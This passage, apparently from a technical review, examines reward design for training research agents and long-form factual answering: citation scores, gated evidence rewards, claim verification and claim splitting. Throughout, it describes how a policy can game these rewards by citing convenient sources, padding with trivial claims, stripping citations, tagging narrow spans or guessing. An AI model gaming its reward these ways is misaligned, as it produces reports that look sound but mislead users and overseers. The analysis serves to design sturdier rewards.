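The stated weights also don't determine how strongly each component affects training. If every report in a group is correctly formatted and its writer made enough searches, their rewards can differ only in the rubric and citation scores. If the rubric scores are equal too, the citation scores alone determine the ranking, despite their weight of 0.2.

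The citation score adapts Shao and colleagues' formula. Zhu and colleagues keep the F1 and the 0.6 and 0.4 weights, but the second part no longer depends only on whether the identifiers exist. It also falls if the cited passages are trivially short, the report cites fewer than six distinct sources, or the citations cluster in one part of the text. These additions would lower the Ostrey report's score from 0.587 to between 0.53 and 0.57, depending on how the citations are spaced. They encourage a well-referenced appearance, which is only loosely related to whether the sources support the claims.

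The judge's instructions are lenient about partial support. A claim counts as partly supported if the source supports more than half of it, even if the source contradicts a small part. A claim with the right event but the wrong year could therefore earn two thirds of full credit.

### Evidence that has to lead to the answer

Zhang and colleagues subordinate their claim check more strictly, counting it only when the agent's final answer is correct. They call the check citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR) and the training algorithm that uses it C-GRPO. The method suits multi-hop questions with short known answers, because each hop can serve as a criterion.

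Before training, a language model splits the question into statements with placeholders for the things the agent has to find. For the question about the scenic road in Ontario, one statement might be "E1 raises money for three health organisations" and another "E2 is one of the organisations that E1 supports". E0 stands for the answer, the body that took over the road.

A judge looks for the name of each placeholder in the agent's final response. A statement is kept only if the response names everything in it, although the names don't have to match those the question's author had in mind. The program inserts the names, and the judge decides whether the stored text of the cited pages fully supports the completed statement. The program then builds a graph that links each supported statement to the things it mentions, and follows the links outwards from the answer. The score is the share of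 all the question's statements that the program reaches. Without the graph, the agent could get credit for finding any charity that supports three health organisations, even one with no connection to the road.

The agent trained only on outcomes took a shortcut to this answer in 21 rounds. The agent trained with C-GRPO took 41 rounds and identified the charity, the hospital and the city, citing a source for each.

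A list of required facts may also lead an agent to accept evidence that nearly fits. In the question about the spy and the novelist, one clue said that the spy's husband had blown his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. The C-GRPO agent instead found a source in which a former acquaintance recognised him. It noticed the mismatch in its reasoning, but cited the source anyway and treated the clue as settled. The agent would earn a reward for this match unless the judge was strict enough to reject it.

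### What the gate prevents

For each attempt $i$, Zhang and colleagues combine the outcome $O_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with the evidence score:

$$R_i = (1-\alpha)\,O_i + \alpha\,O_i\,\hat{K}_i$$

Here $\hat{K}_i$ is the attempt's evidence score divided by the highest score in its group, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. A wrong answer always gets a reward of 0, and a correct one gets between 0.7 and 1, depending on $\hat{K}_i$.

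Without the gate, GRPO could reinforce a wrong answer with good evidence as strongly as a correct one, even though the weight on evidence is only 0.3. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three of four attempts exceed the length limit and score 0, while the fourth gives a wrong answer with some well-cited facts and earns 0.3. The mean would be 0.075 and the standard deviation 0.13, so the wrong answer would get an advantage of 1.73. A correct answer with a reward of 1 would get the same advantage in its place, because the division removes the difference in scale.

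Zhang and colleagues report that groups with few correct answers or many overlong attempts are common early in training, and that removing the gate led to a much weaker agent. The gate also stops the policy from abandoning the answer and collecting citations for the easier clues instead.

However, it leaves much useful work unrewarded. An agent that establishes nine of ten facts but gets the last one wrong earns 0, the same as one that invents everything. An agent that admits it couldn't find the answer also earns 0, so it has nothing to lose by guessing. When all eight attempts fail, the evidence score can't separate them, whereas the ungated citation score in *To Answer or to Abstain* can.

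The gate can also reward lucky guesses. A correct answer with no supported statements earns 0.7, and if it is the only correct answer in its group, the update reinforces it as strongly as a fully documented one. Evidence affects the update only when at least two attempts in the group succeed and differ in how well they document the answer. Even then, the best-documented attempt earns the full reward of 1 even if it establishes only two facts out of ten, provided no other attempt establishes more.

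CaRR also checks only the statements derived from the question. If a correct response includes an invented detail that none of those statements covers, its reward doesn't change. Checking every claim in the response could catch the detail, and a developer could put that check behind the same gate.

Counting citations only when the answer is correct is also difficult for long reports, because a question about free buses has no single correct answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not transfer directly to open-ended questions, which often leave some requirements unstated. A developer could instead require a minimum rubric score before citations count, but a report that narrowly missed the threshold would get no credit for accurate citations, and the rubric judge's mistakes would determine which reports fell just short.

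## The view that answers should be checked against independent evidence

Suppose the agent researching free buses in Ostrey finds two pages about traffic. A leaflet from the group that campaigned for the scheme says car traffic fell by 8 percent. A university's traffic count shows a fall of 3 percent, and the university says roadworks may explain even that. If the report states 8 percent and cites the leaflet, a claim check gives full credit. The university's count doesn't affect the score, because the program reads only the pages the report cites.

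An agent could pick up this habit without intending to mislead. A short, confident sentence in a leaflet is easy to restate accurately, but a summary of a careful study may drop its qualifications and score lower. If reports built on convenient sources score a little higher than the rest of their group, GRPO makes them more likely. Checking against the whole tool log would help only if the agent had opened the university's page, and an agent can also learn which searches not to run. On this view, the checker should find its own evidence, so that the agent can't choose the pages that decide its score.

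The experiments behind this view train models to answer long questions mostly from memory, with no search tool or citations, so the evidence for checking their answers has to come from outside. Because these models aren't trained to write reports from retrieved pages, the results apply to deep research agents only by analogy.

### A search for every claim

The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta, builds on VeriScore, an evaluation method from 2024. VeriScore extracts the verifiable claims from an answer, runs a web search for each one and uses a language model to judge whether the results support it. The first term of the reward is $F/(T+1)$, where $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ is the number with support. The reward adds the logarithmic term for detail, weighted by λ, and the judge's bonus. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. If searches supported only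 the start date, the passenger numbers and the cost of Ostrey's scheme, and the extractor split claim 3 in two, the report would have three supported claims out of seven and a first term of 3/8, or 0.375.

Meta's team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 7,000 questions that a larger Llama model had written. The team sampled ten answers to each of 3,000 questions and fine-tuned the model on the answer to each question with the highest share of supported claims. It used the other 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning, in which the model made four attempts at each question and the answers were checked against evidence from Google Search.

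On average over six benchmarks, the share of unsupported claims fell from 55.0 to 31.9 percent. The number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. The gains varied by benchmark. Precision, the share of claims with support, rose from 60.0 to 79.4 percent on LongFact, a set of questions that need answers of several paragraphs, and from 22.2 to 54.8 percent on the hardest questions in a set called Factory.

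The team also trained versions of the model with parts of the reward removed. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and judge's bonus | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
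| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The main results come from the version with λ = 0, which has no logarithmic term. Answers may still have become more detailed because, as Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the first term also rises with the number of claims when precision stays the same. The judge's bonus mattered more, because without it the policy increasingly made true statements that had little to do with the question.

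Training on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, without reinforcement learning, reached almost the same precision (67.8 percent) but a win rate of only 37.8 percent. This doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is better, because the team chose the pairs for precision and similar length, with no judge of relevance. No humans checked the answers, and the team used VeriScore for both the reward and the final measurements, although with different models doing the extracting and judging.

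### One verdict for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the average over claims with a single verdict. A program selects the eight most relevant passages from a small set of web pages, and a model checks the entire answer against them. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.

A claim can pass this test without any support. The invented survey in the Ostrey report would pass unless one of the passages gave a different result, and so would the plans of neighbouring towns. But if one passage contained the university's figure of 3 percent, the whole report would get 0.

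The evidence is also less independent than the results of a fresh search would be. Chen, Asai and colleagues collected the pages before training by searching Google for the response that came with each question in their dataset of conversations with OpenAI's models. The policy didn't influence which pages were collected, but the pages might not cover points in its answer that the earlier response had left out.

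They argue that a single verdict is less noisy than a continuous score. An average over claims can change when the policy changes only its style, and a failed search counts against a true claim. Searching for contradictions doesn't require extracting claims, and if all the retrieved pages are irrelevant, every answer in the group gets the same reward, so the group doesn't affect the update.

GRPO strengthens this argument because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which can magnify small scoring errors. Suppose four equally good answers score 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.82 because the verifier is slightly inconsistent. The standard deviation is 0.008, so the last answer gets an advantage of 1.51. If the verifier had marked each answer pass or fail, all four would have passed and produced no update. Meta's team used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation,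 so small differences in reward stayed small.

In experiments by Chen, Asai and colleagues with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the binary reward lowered the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9 to 37.5 percent, and a VeriScore reward lowered it to 40.6 percent. On short questions, where the model could decline to answer, wrong answers fell from 60.6 to 27.6 percent with the binary reward and to 42.3 percent with VeriScore. In biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6).

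The rewards differed most in their effect on general answers. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares responses to everyday requests, the score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward. The average score over ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding rose from 61.6 to 62.2 with the binary reward and fell to 59.6 with VeriScore.

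However, the drop on AlpacaEval may have another cause. The description of the VeriScore reward in this comparison mentions no bonus for relevance, and Meta's version without that bonus also did worse with its judge. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried converting VeriScore to pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5, and rating the whole answer from 0 to 10. Both still harmed quality, so neither a binary score nor a reading of the whole answer was enough by itself. The binary reward also needed a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model, because with a weak penalty the policy passed by writing very short answers.

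### How often a long report would pass

A pass-or-fail reward teaches GRPO something only when a group contains both a pass and a failure. If each claim passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, a report with $n$ claims passes with probability $p^n$. The chance that a group of $G$ reports contains both outcomes is

$$1-(p^n)^G-(1-p^n)^G$$

For groups of eight, this gives the following shares of useful groups.

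| Claims per report | 90% of claims pass | 95% pass | 99% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 98% | 55% |
| 40 | 11% | 67% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 5% | 97% |

The binary reward therefore suits short answers, or a policy that already makes very few mistakes. A policy that gets one claim in ten wrong would learn nothing from most groups of forty-claim reports. In practice mistakes cluster, and all eight attempts share the difficulty of the question, so groups containing both passing and failing reports would probably be rarer than the table suggests. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to verify claims, describes the same problem for any output with several parts that must all be right.

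When only one report in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65, so the update strongly reinforces whatever set it apart, which may only be its length. If each claim has a 95 percent chance of passing, a forty-claim report passes 13 percent of the time. Raising the chance per claim to 98 percent would increase this to 45 percent, but cutting the report to ten claims would increase it to 60 percent.

Long reports also weaken the argument about noise. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2 percent of true claims, the average score of a flawless forty-claim report falls by only 0.02, but under an all-or-nothing rule the report fails 55 percent of the time. A model that reads the whole answer at once may make fewer false rejections than forty separate checks, but its false-rejection rate would have to be very low.

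Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured pass rates under a stricter rule, which fails an answer if any sentence is unsupported or contradicted. Before training, 21.4 percent of Qwen3-4B's answers passed, averaged over four test sets, two of which supplied source texts. The answers had about 16 factual sentences each. Almost no biographies written from memory passed. At the same error rate per sentence, an answer with 40 factual sentences would pass about 2 percent of the time, and only one in six groups of eight such answers would contain a pass.

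Training on this rule alone raised the pass rate to 41.2 percent. But the number of factual sentences fell from 16.0 to 11.7, and a score for covering the points a good answer needs fell from 0.459 to 0.334. The model's win rate in creative writing also fell, from 20.8 to 10.8 percent. This conflicts with the finding of Chen, Asai and colleagues that a binary reward leaves other skills intact. The stricter rule may explain the difference, since it penalizes true sentences whose claims aren't in the evidence.

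A developer can keep the pass-or-fail verdict and add other terms to it. Wang and colleagues gave the verdict a weight of 0.5, coverage 0.4 and a judge's preference 0.1. With this mixture, the pass rate rose only to 27.3 percent, but coverage reached 0.499 and the number of factual sentences rose to 24.9. When every answer in a group fails, the mixture still produces an update, but that update depends entirely on coverage and preference and could favour answers with more unsupported sentences.

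*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) instead adds 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to the reward for each correct claim and subtracts 0.6 for each incorrect one, provided the answer passes separate checks of format and relevance. Adding a claim raises the expected reward if the claim is more than 60 percent likely to be right, however many claims the answer already has. If the claim scores were averaged, adding a claim that is 70 percent likely to be right would lower the expected score of an otherwise perfect answer.

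The full method raised accuracy from 74.5 to 90.2 percent on LongFact and from 45.7 to 65.9 percent on biographies, while Meta's method reached 79.4 and 47.1 percent. The reward in the full method added only 0.4 and 1.2 points of these gains. Most of them came from earlier training stages, which taught the model to list its claims and state its confidence in each.

### Checking against verified memories

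Running searches for every attempt is slow, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, do all the searching before training starts. They call their framework KLCF. For each question, they sample eight answers from the base model, extract the claims and check them against a copy of Wikipedia. They remove duplicates and trivia from the supported claims and use the rest as a checklist for that question. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small model to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

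During reinforcement learning, a program compares each new answer with the checklist and labels every item consistent, contradicted or missing. Suppose an answer gets six of ten items right, contradicts one and omits three. Its recall is 6/10, and its precision on the items it attempted is 6/7. If the small model gives the answer's claims an average truth score of 0.8, the best-performing weights produce

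$$\tfrac14 \times 0.60 + \tfrac14 \times 0.86 + \tfrac12 \times 0.80 = 0.76$$

before smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

KLCF raised the share of supported facts in a 14-billion-parameter model's biographies from 46.8 to 61.2 percent. A reward based on FActScore, the older method of checking atomic facts against Wikipedia, raised it to 54.8 percent. On questions drawn from Wikipedia articles, the FActScore reward reduced recall from 0.661 to 0.532, while KLCF raised it slightly to 0.681. However, when training began from a model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the FActScore reward did better on biographies, with 57.6 percent of facts supported, compared with 55.7 percent for KLCF.

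The checklist keeps the policy from becoming too cautious. With the truth score alone, the share of supported facts in biographies rose to 69.6 percent, but recall on the Wikipedia questions fell to 0.369. With the checklist alone, recall was 0.678, but the share of supported facts was only 48.8 percent.

KLCF is the hardest of these methods to transfer to report writing. Its checklist contains only facts that the base model could already produce, but a deep research agent searches for facts that its model lacks. No base model would contain the number of people who rode Ostrey's buses last year, so the small model's verdict on that figure would be a guess. Li and colleagues acknowledge that KLCF works only for answers from memory and that it may reinforce the base model's errors. A developer could instead build the checklist from independent searches, and it would then closely resemble the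 document-backed criteria in Zhu and colleagues' rubrics.

### What happened when other teams retrained the models

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models with both the VeriScore reward and the binary reward. This time the VeriScore reward included a relevance term. The table gives average F1 scores on five benchmarks, with precision in brackets. F1 combines precision with a measure of recall based on how many supported claims an answer contains.

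| Model | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 (55.1) | 59.9 (55.5) | 59.7 (54.9) |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 (60.2) | 65.2 (60.3) | 65.8 (62.7) |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 (62.7) | 69.2 (64.9) | 68.5 (63.8) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 (56.4) | 59.5 (54.4) | 60.1 (54.6) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 (62.9) | 68.0 (63.0) | 68.1 (62.6) |

The two rewards never differed by more than 0.7 points of F1, so the choice between dense and all-or-nothing scoring made little difference here. Neither reward much improved precision, the share of claims that had support. The Llama models improved because they included more supported claims.

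These results are hard to reconcile with those of Chen, Asai and colleagues, whose binary reward raised Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies from about 24 to 54 percent. When Luo and colleagues trained the same model with the same kind of reward, its precision on biographies fell from 30.7 to 29.6 percent. The teams used different training questions and checkers. Luo and colleagues were also comparing the rewards with their own method, which gave them less reason to tune the rewards carefully.

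Their method uses independent evidence to prepare training examples rather than to compute rewards. VeriScore rates each step of a model's reasoning, GPT-5 rewrites the answer to rely only on the steps with good ratings, and the model learns to imitate the rewritten answer. This raised Qwen3-8B's precision to 70.8 percent and its F1 to 69.1.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce Meta's result and also found small gains. Precision rose from 35.8 to 36.9 percent on biographies and from 61.9 to 64.7 percent on a set of everyday factual requests, while the number of supported claims fell slightly on both. But they ran only 400 training steps, about 11 percent of the original number, and updated a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. Their result is therefore weak evidence of what the full training run would achieve.

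They also found that the choice of evidence affected scores more than the choice of training method. When they checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points and the ranking of the methods changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Even when the policy doesn't choose the evidence, somebody else does, and a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it.

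For a deep research agent, access to sources probably matters more than any of these rewards. When Luo and colleagues gave the original Qwen3-8B retrieved text, its F1 on biographies rose from 39.9 to 84.4, whereas their best training method without retrieval reached about 50. An agent that searches already has most of this benefit, so a reward that reduces recall errors has less left to correct.

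A developer could still use independent evidence to catch the convenient leaflet, by requiring the cited page to support each claim and running separate searches only to look for contradictions. The invented survey would then fail because its source doesn't exist, and the claim of an 8 percent fall in traffic would fail if the search found the university's count. An obscure but accurate claim, such as the date on a council notice that no search engine has indexed, would pass because the cited page supports it.

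## How finely to split a report into claims

Most of these rewards start from a list of claims, and the way a program draws up that list changes the score before any verifier reads a page. Suppose the report on Ostrey's free buses contains this sentence:

> On 1 March 2023, Ostrey made all 14 of its bus routes free for residents and visitors, at a cost of €6 million in the first year.

The cited pages confirm the date, the cost and the free travel for visitors, but they list only 12 routes. The sentence scores 0 if it is checked as a single claim, because one detail has no support, and 0.75 if it is split into four claims. A verifier that can return "partly supported" would give the whole sentence a score in between, such as the 0.5 in Thomson's reward.

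Splitting also gives detailed sentences more weight. Suppose the only other sentence in the report is the invented survey result. Without splitting, the report scores 0 out of 2. With splitting, it scores 3 out of 5, because four of the five claims come from the first sentence.

The policy may learn different habits depending on how finely the program splits sentences. Say the agent is certain of three details in a sentence but only 60 percent sure of a fourth, the number of routes. Including the number lowers the sentence's expected score from 1 to 0.6 if the program scores the sentence whole, but to 0.9 if it scores each detail separately. Coarse claims therefore discourage doubtful details much more strongly, which might suit a legal memo better than a broad survey.

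### When the facts pass but the link fails

Splitting can also hide an error. A simple splitter turns the sentence "Passenger numbers rose from 3.2 million to 4.1 million because Ostrey abolished fares" into two claims, that passenger numbers rose and that Ostrey abolished fares. Neither claim includes the "because". Both pass, so the sentence scores 1 even if no source attributes the rise to free travel.

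Comparisons can fail in the same way. Suppose the report states that bus use grew by 28 percent in Ostrey, faster than the 20 percent in Marle. Each figure matches its source, but Marle's covers only six months, so the sources don't support "faster". If the splitter keeps only the two figures, that error goes unchecked.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested how well checkers catch such errors. They had GPT-4o mini divide 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books into events. An algorithm shuffled the events, and the model then wrote them up as if they had happened in the new order. In their example, a man is violent before the couple break up and the woman goes out with someone else. Reversing the order makes her outing look like the cause of the violence, although every event did happen.

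The test measured how often a checker scored a correct summary above an altered one, so guessing would get 50 percent. With GPT-4o mini, FActScore's method of verifying facts one at a time got 50.5 percent, while judging the whole summary at once got 64.2 percent. A current model would probably do better on whole summaries, but it couldn't fix the fact-by-fact check, because a list of separate facts loses the order of events. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that also verifies the order, and it beat the existing fine-grained methods by more than 8 percent.

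Judging all parts of a claim together has the opposite weakness. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong evidence for two parts can outweigh a contradiction of the third. A splitter can avoid both problems by listing the causal link as a separate claim, such as "The end of fares caused the rise in passenger numbers." The sentence about passengers would then score two thirds.

### What makes a usable claim

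*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim's atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it. The sentence about 14 bus routes has an atomicity of 2, and each of its four parts has an atomicity of 0. Splitting further produces partly trivial fragments with an atomicity of −1, such as "String exists" from a sentence about a poetry collection called *The String*.

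Decontextualisation means rewriting a claim so that it makes sense on its own, as Thomson's extractor does. A claim is check-worthy if evidence could show it to be true or false and the answer would matter to a reader. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) gives "12 Feb. 2025 is a date" as an example that meets only the first condition.

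Very small claims tend to lose their qualifiers. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. RefChecker, an older tool that writes claims as a subject, a relation and an object, turns part of this into "France has population of 64.5 million". A page whose figure includes the overseas departments would contradict that claim, even though the original sentence was correct.

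VeriScore keeps the qualifiers in the claim, so one wrong year makes the whole claim fail. *TriQua* attaches the qualifiers to a core statement and scores each one separately, so the French sentence would lose only a third of its credit for a wrong year. On 157 hand-checked biographies, its scores differed from the human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.092 when a claim and its qualifiers passed or failed together. But the human score was the share of small facts with support, which favours any method that counts small units.

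A splitter that rewrites claims to make them readable may add things the writer never wrote. On LongFact, two judge models found that 97.0 and 95.7 percent of VeriScore's claims followed from the original text, compared with 98.5 and 98.1 percent of *TriQua*'s, though VeriScore's claims were more self-contained. At an error rate of 3 percent, the policy gains or loses reward for about one statement it didn't make in a report with forty claims. An addition can also hide a mistake. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a splitter that replaces a wrong date of birth in a biography with the right one, so the false claim passes.

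Trivial correct claims make errors count for less. Adding four of them to the sentence about bus routes would raise its score from 0.75 to 0.875, and a policy could learn to add such claims itself. Duplicates raise or lower the score, depending on whether the repeated claim is right. In a study by Magomere and colleagues, three co-authors rated splits of 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced which claims. The claims from FActScore's prompt covered the content well but overlapped so much that they scored close to zero for uniqueness.

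### Does splitting make verdicts more accurate?

The evidence that smaller claims produce better verdicts is mixed, although they look easier to verify. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy while multiplying the cost by two to four. Liu and colleagues got a similar result with a much newer model, Qwen3.5-397B, on short claims that came with their evidence. The model's F1 was 86.2 percent without splitting, 85.9 when *TriQua* split the claims, 83.6 with VeriScore and 81.1 with RefChecker.

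Studies disagree on whether splitting numerical claims helps. *QuanTemp* (2024) attributed a 31.6 percent improvement to splitting, and found comparisons especially hard because a checker has to separate the quantities and then reason about them together. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made verification worse, because some questions drew the model towards side issues.

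Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, propose that splitting helps only if each part comes with its own evidence. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts, and annotators labelled each part and marked the relevant passages in news articles. Qwen3-14B then judged the rumours. Its macro-F1, which averages the F1 for true and false rumours, was 0.564 without splitting and 0.627 with the parts, their labels and the matching passages. When the researchers repeated all the articles after every part instead, the score was 0.587, not a statistically significant improvement. On another set of claims, with repeated evidence and no labels, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

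Much of the improvement came from the labels, though, since they gave the model the correct verdict on every part. With matching passages but no labels, the score on the rumours was 0.549, slightly worse than without splitting.

These results apply only partly to a claim-check reward. The tests give one verdict on the original claim, and several reject it if any part fails, whereas a reward that averages the verdicts on the parts penalizes a single mistake less. But the parts of a split sentence normally keep all of its citations, which resembles the repeated evidence that Akhter and colleagues found unhelpful. A program could instead select a passage from the tool log for each part.

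The best size for a claim also depends on the verifier. Lu and colleagues took facts from biographies and repeatedly merged them in pairs to make claims containing up to sixteen facts. They gave these claims to three small models, prompting each in three ways, and measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false". Llama 3 8B with retrieved passages was most confident about single facts, while a 3-billion-parameter T5 model trained for this task was most confident about claims containing four. A developer who changes the verifier may therefore also need to change the splitter.

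### Training the splitter

Lu and colleagues trained a small network to decide repeatedly whether to split a claim further. Its reward was the change in the verifier's confidence, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. On average, confidence was 0.07 higher than with existing methods. Accuracy was 0.12 higher, but only on text from the search engine Perplexity. On four-fact claims from ChatGPT, checked against retrieved passages, the trained splitter had the highest confidence of the five methods compared (0.644) and the lowest accuracy (0.652, against 0.809 to 0.887 for the others). It had learned to produce claims that raised the verifier's confidence but that the verifier did not always judge correctly.

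Magomere and colleagues used labelled sentences instead, so that they could reward correct verdicts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first imitated splits by a model fifty times its size. It then trained with GRPO on about 2,300 examples, with equal rewards for format, verification and quality. If the verifier gives the $m$ claims from a sentence probabilities $p_1$ to $p_m$ of being supported, and $\ell$ is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one, the verification reward is

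$$r = 1-(\bar p-\ell)^2, \qquad \bar p=(p_1p_2\cdots p_m)^{1/m}$$

Suppose the false sentence about bus routes yields four claims with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Then $\bar p$ is 0.52 and the reward is 0.73. If the splitter added sixteen trivial claims at 0.9, $\bar p$ would rise to 0.81 and the reward would fall to 0.35, so the formula discourages padding. A judge sets the quality reward, using a checklist to assess whether each claim is verifiable, relevant and explicit, keeps its qualifiers and adds nothing. The model also has to list causal, comparative and other relationships before it writes the claims, so it doesn't lose them.

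The table gives averages over six test settings, with the same verifier for most of the splitters.

| Splitter | Claims per input | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt, 8B model | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore prompt, 8B model | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Lu and colleagues' trained splitter | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| Magomere and colleagues' prompt, 8B model, untrained | 7.8 | 69.2 |
| Same prompt, 70B model, untrained | 8.2 | 71.3 |
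| Same prompt, 8B model, trained | 8.1 | 71.8 |

Very coarse and very fine splitting both did badly. On one set of long responses, the verifier caught only 8 percent of the unsupported ones when it used the splitter that produced fewer than two claims per input. Training the splitter worked, but a larger model with the same prompt came within half a point, so the main benefit of training is that a smaller model can do the splitting.

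Trained with only the format and verification rewards, without the checklist or the imitation stage, the splitter wrote fewer claims per sentence (1.5 instead of 2.0). Its macro-F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7 percent on text like its training data but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 percent on FELM, a set of general-knowledge answers. The full method scored 67.2 percent on FELM, still below the untrained model. A splitter can adapt too closely to one verifier and one type of text even when it trains on correct labels.

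Huang left the verifier out altogether and rewarded three properties of the split itself. Completeness is the probability that the claims together imply the original sentence. Correctness is the share of claims that follow from it. Semantic entropy groups claims that overlap in meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups:

$$-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C)$$

Here $P(C)$ is the share of claims in group $C$. With natural logarithms, four distinct claims score 1.39, an unsplit sentence scores 0, and repeating one of the four claims lowers the score to 1.33. But inventing an unrelated fifth claim raises the score to 1.61, so this measure is safe only when combined with a check for correctness. One small Llama model in the comparison had by far the highest entropy, but only 11 percent of its claims followed from the original.

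Training on all three changed little. Entropy rose from 0.253 to 0.282, while completeness and correctness stayed almost the same as after imitation training, at about 94 and 99 percent. The test items contained only about 1.5 facts each, so there wasn't much to split. The trained model's splits were mostly faithful to the original sentences, but they didn't help with verification. In a separate test, the best of seven fact-checkers had a balanced accuracy of 74.7 percent on whole claims and 72.4 percent on the splits.

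### Claims without a citation

Once a program has a list of claims, it has to decide which ones need evidence and where to look for it. *DEER* classifies claims on both points.

| Type | Meaning | Example | Checked against a source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has its own citation | "Ostrey abolished bus fares on 1 March 2023 [P1]." | Yes |
| B | Relies on a citation in the same paragraph | "The change also applied to visitors." | Yes |
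| C | Relies on a citation in an earlier paragraph | "Fares had ended that March." | Yes |
| D | Recaps the report | "The sections above covered the scheme's costs." | No |
| E | Needs no citation | "A bus can carry more people than a car." | No |
| F | Needs a source but has none | "Two neighbouring towns have voted to copy the scheme." | No |

For types B and C, a language model identifies the earlier sentence that the claim depends on, and the claim inherits that sentence's citations. The verifier then checks the claim against those pages as usual, so a wrong guess doesn't earn credit unless the page happens to support the claim. In the reports that *DEER* examined, 37.5 percent of the claims of types A to C had no citation of their own. Recovering sources raised the share that the program could check from 62.5 to about 91 percent.

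On 131 uncited claims that the model had classified correctly, it recovered 74 percent of the right citations, and 71 percent of those it recovered were right. Taking every citation from a window of fifteen sentences recovered 93 percent of the right ones, but only 56 percent of those taken were right. *DEER* uses the more precise method, but a training reward might do better with the fifteen-sentence window, because an unnecessary page mostly adds reading time, while a missing page makes a sound claim fail.

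In training, type F claims need to count as failures. *DEER*'s factuality score leaves them out, because it is the share of claims of types A to C that have support. Suppose the six-claim Ostrey report yields seven claims, because the one about cost and parking splits in two. Three of the six cited claims pass, so the score is 0.5, and the uncited claim about neighbouring towns doesn't count. If the agent also removed the citations from the claims about traffic and the survey, and the program found no other source for them, they would become type F and the score would rise to 0.75. An evaluator would notice the missing citations in *DEER*'s separate measure of evidence coverage, but the factuality score alone would reward the policy for removing them. Counting type F as a failure keeps the score at three out of seven in both cases.

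This makes the classification important, because a claim that *DEER*'s program mistakes for common knowledge goes unchecked. On two reports that people had annotated, the program, using GPT-5-mini, had an F1 of 79 percent at separating types A to C from the rest and about 68 percent over all six types.

### Who should draw the boundaries

Extracting claims sentence by sentence makes it easy to trace a verdict back to the words that caused it, which a developer needs to assign rewards to individual sentences. However, it can miss links between sentences. Magomere and colleagues give their splitter two sentences of context on each side, but acknowledge that it can still miss relationships that span longer passages. Extracting claims from whole paragraphs, as in Thomson's reward, is more likely to keep such links, but it requires more rewriting, which creates more opportunities to add or lose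 information.

The number of claims also depends on which model extracts them. In the reports annotated for *DEER*, people found 7.2 claims per paragraph. GPT-5-mini extracted only 5.2, but these covered 91 percent of the content of the human claims, which suggests that it often put several facts in one claim. GPT-5.2, working on smaller batches of sentences, extracted 7.9 and covered 96 percent. Since GRPO compares reports within a group, every report in the group should go through the same extractor with the same settings, so that differences in splitting aren't mistaken for differences in faithfulness.

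Tagged spans avoid much of this work. The policy marks the text that a source supports, as Shao and colleagues' agent does with its citation tags, so the program can compare exactly those words with the right page. But the policy then also chooses what gets checked. In the sentence about bus routes, it could tag only the date and the cost. If the reward ignored untagged text, the sentence would score 2 out of 2 despite giving the wrong number of routes. In the sentence about passengers, it could tag the two facts but not the "because" that links them. GRPO will favour narrow tags whenever they score better.

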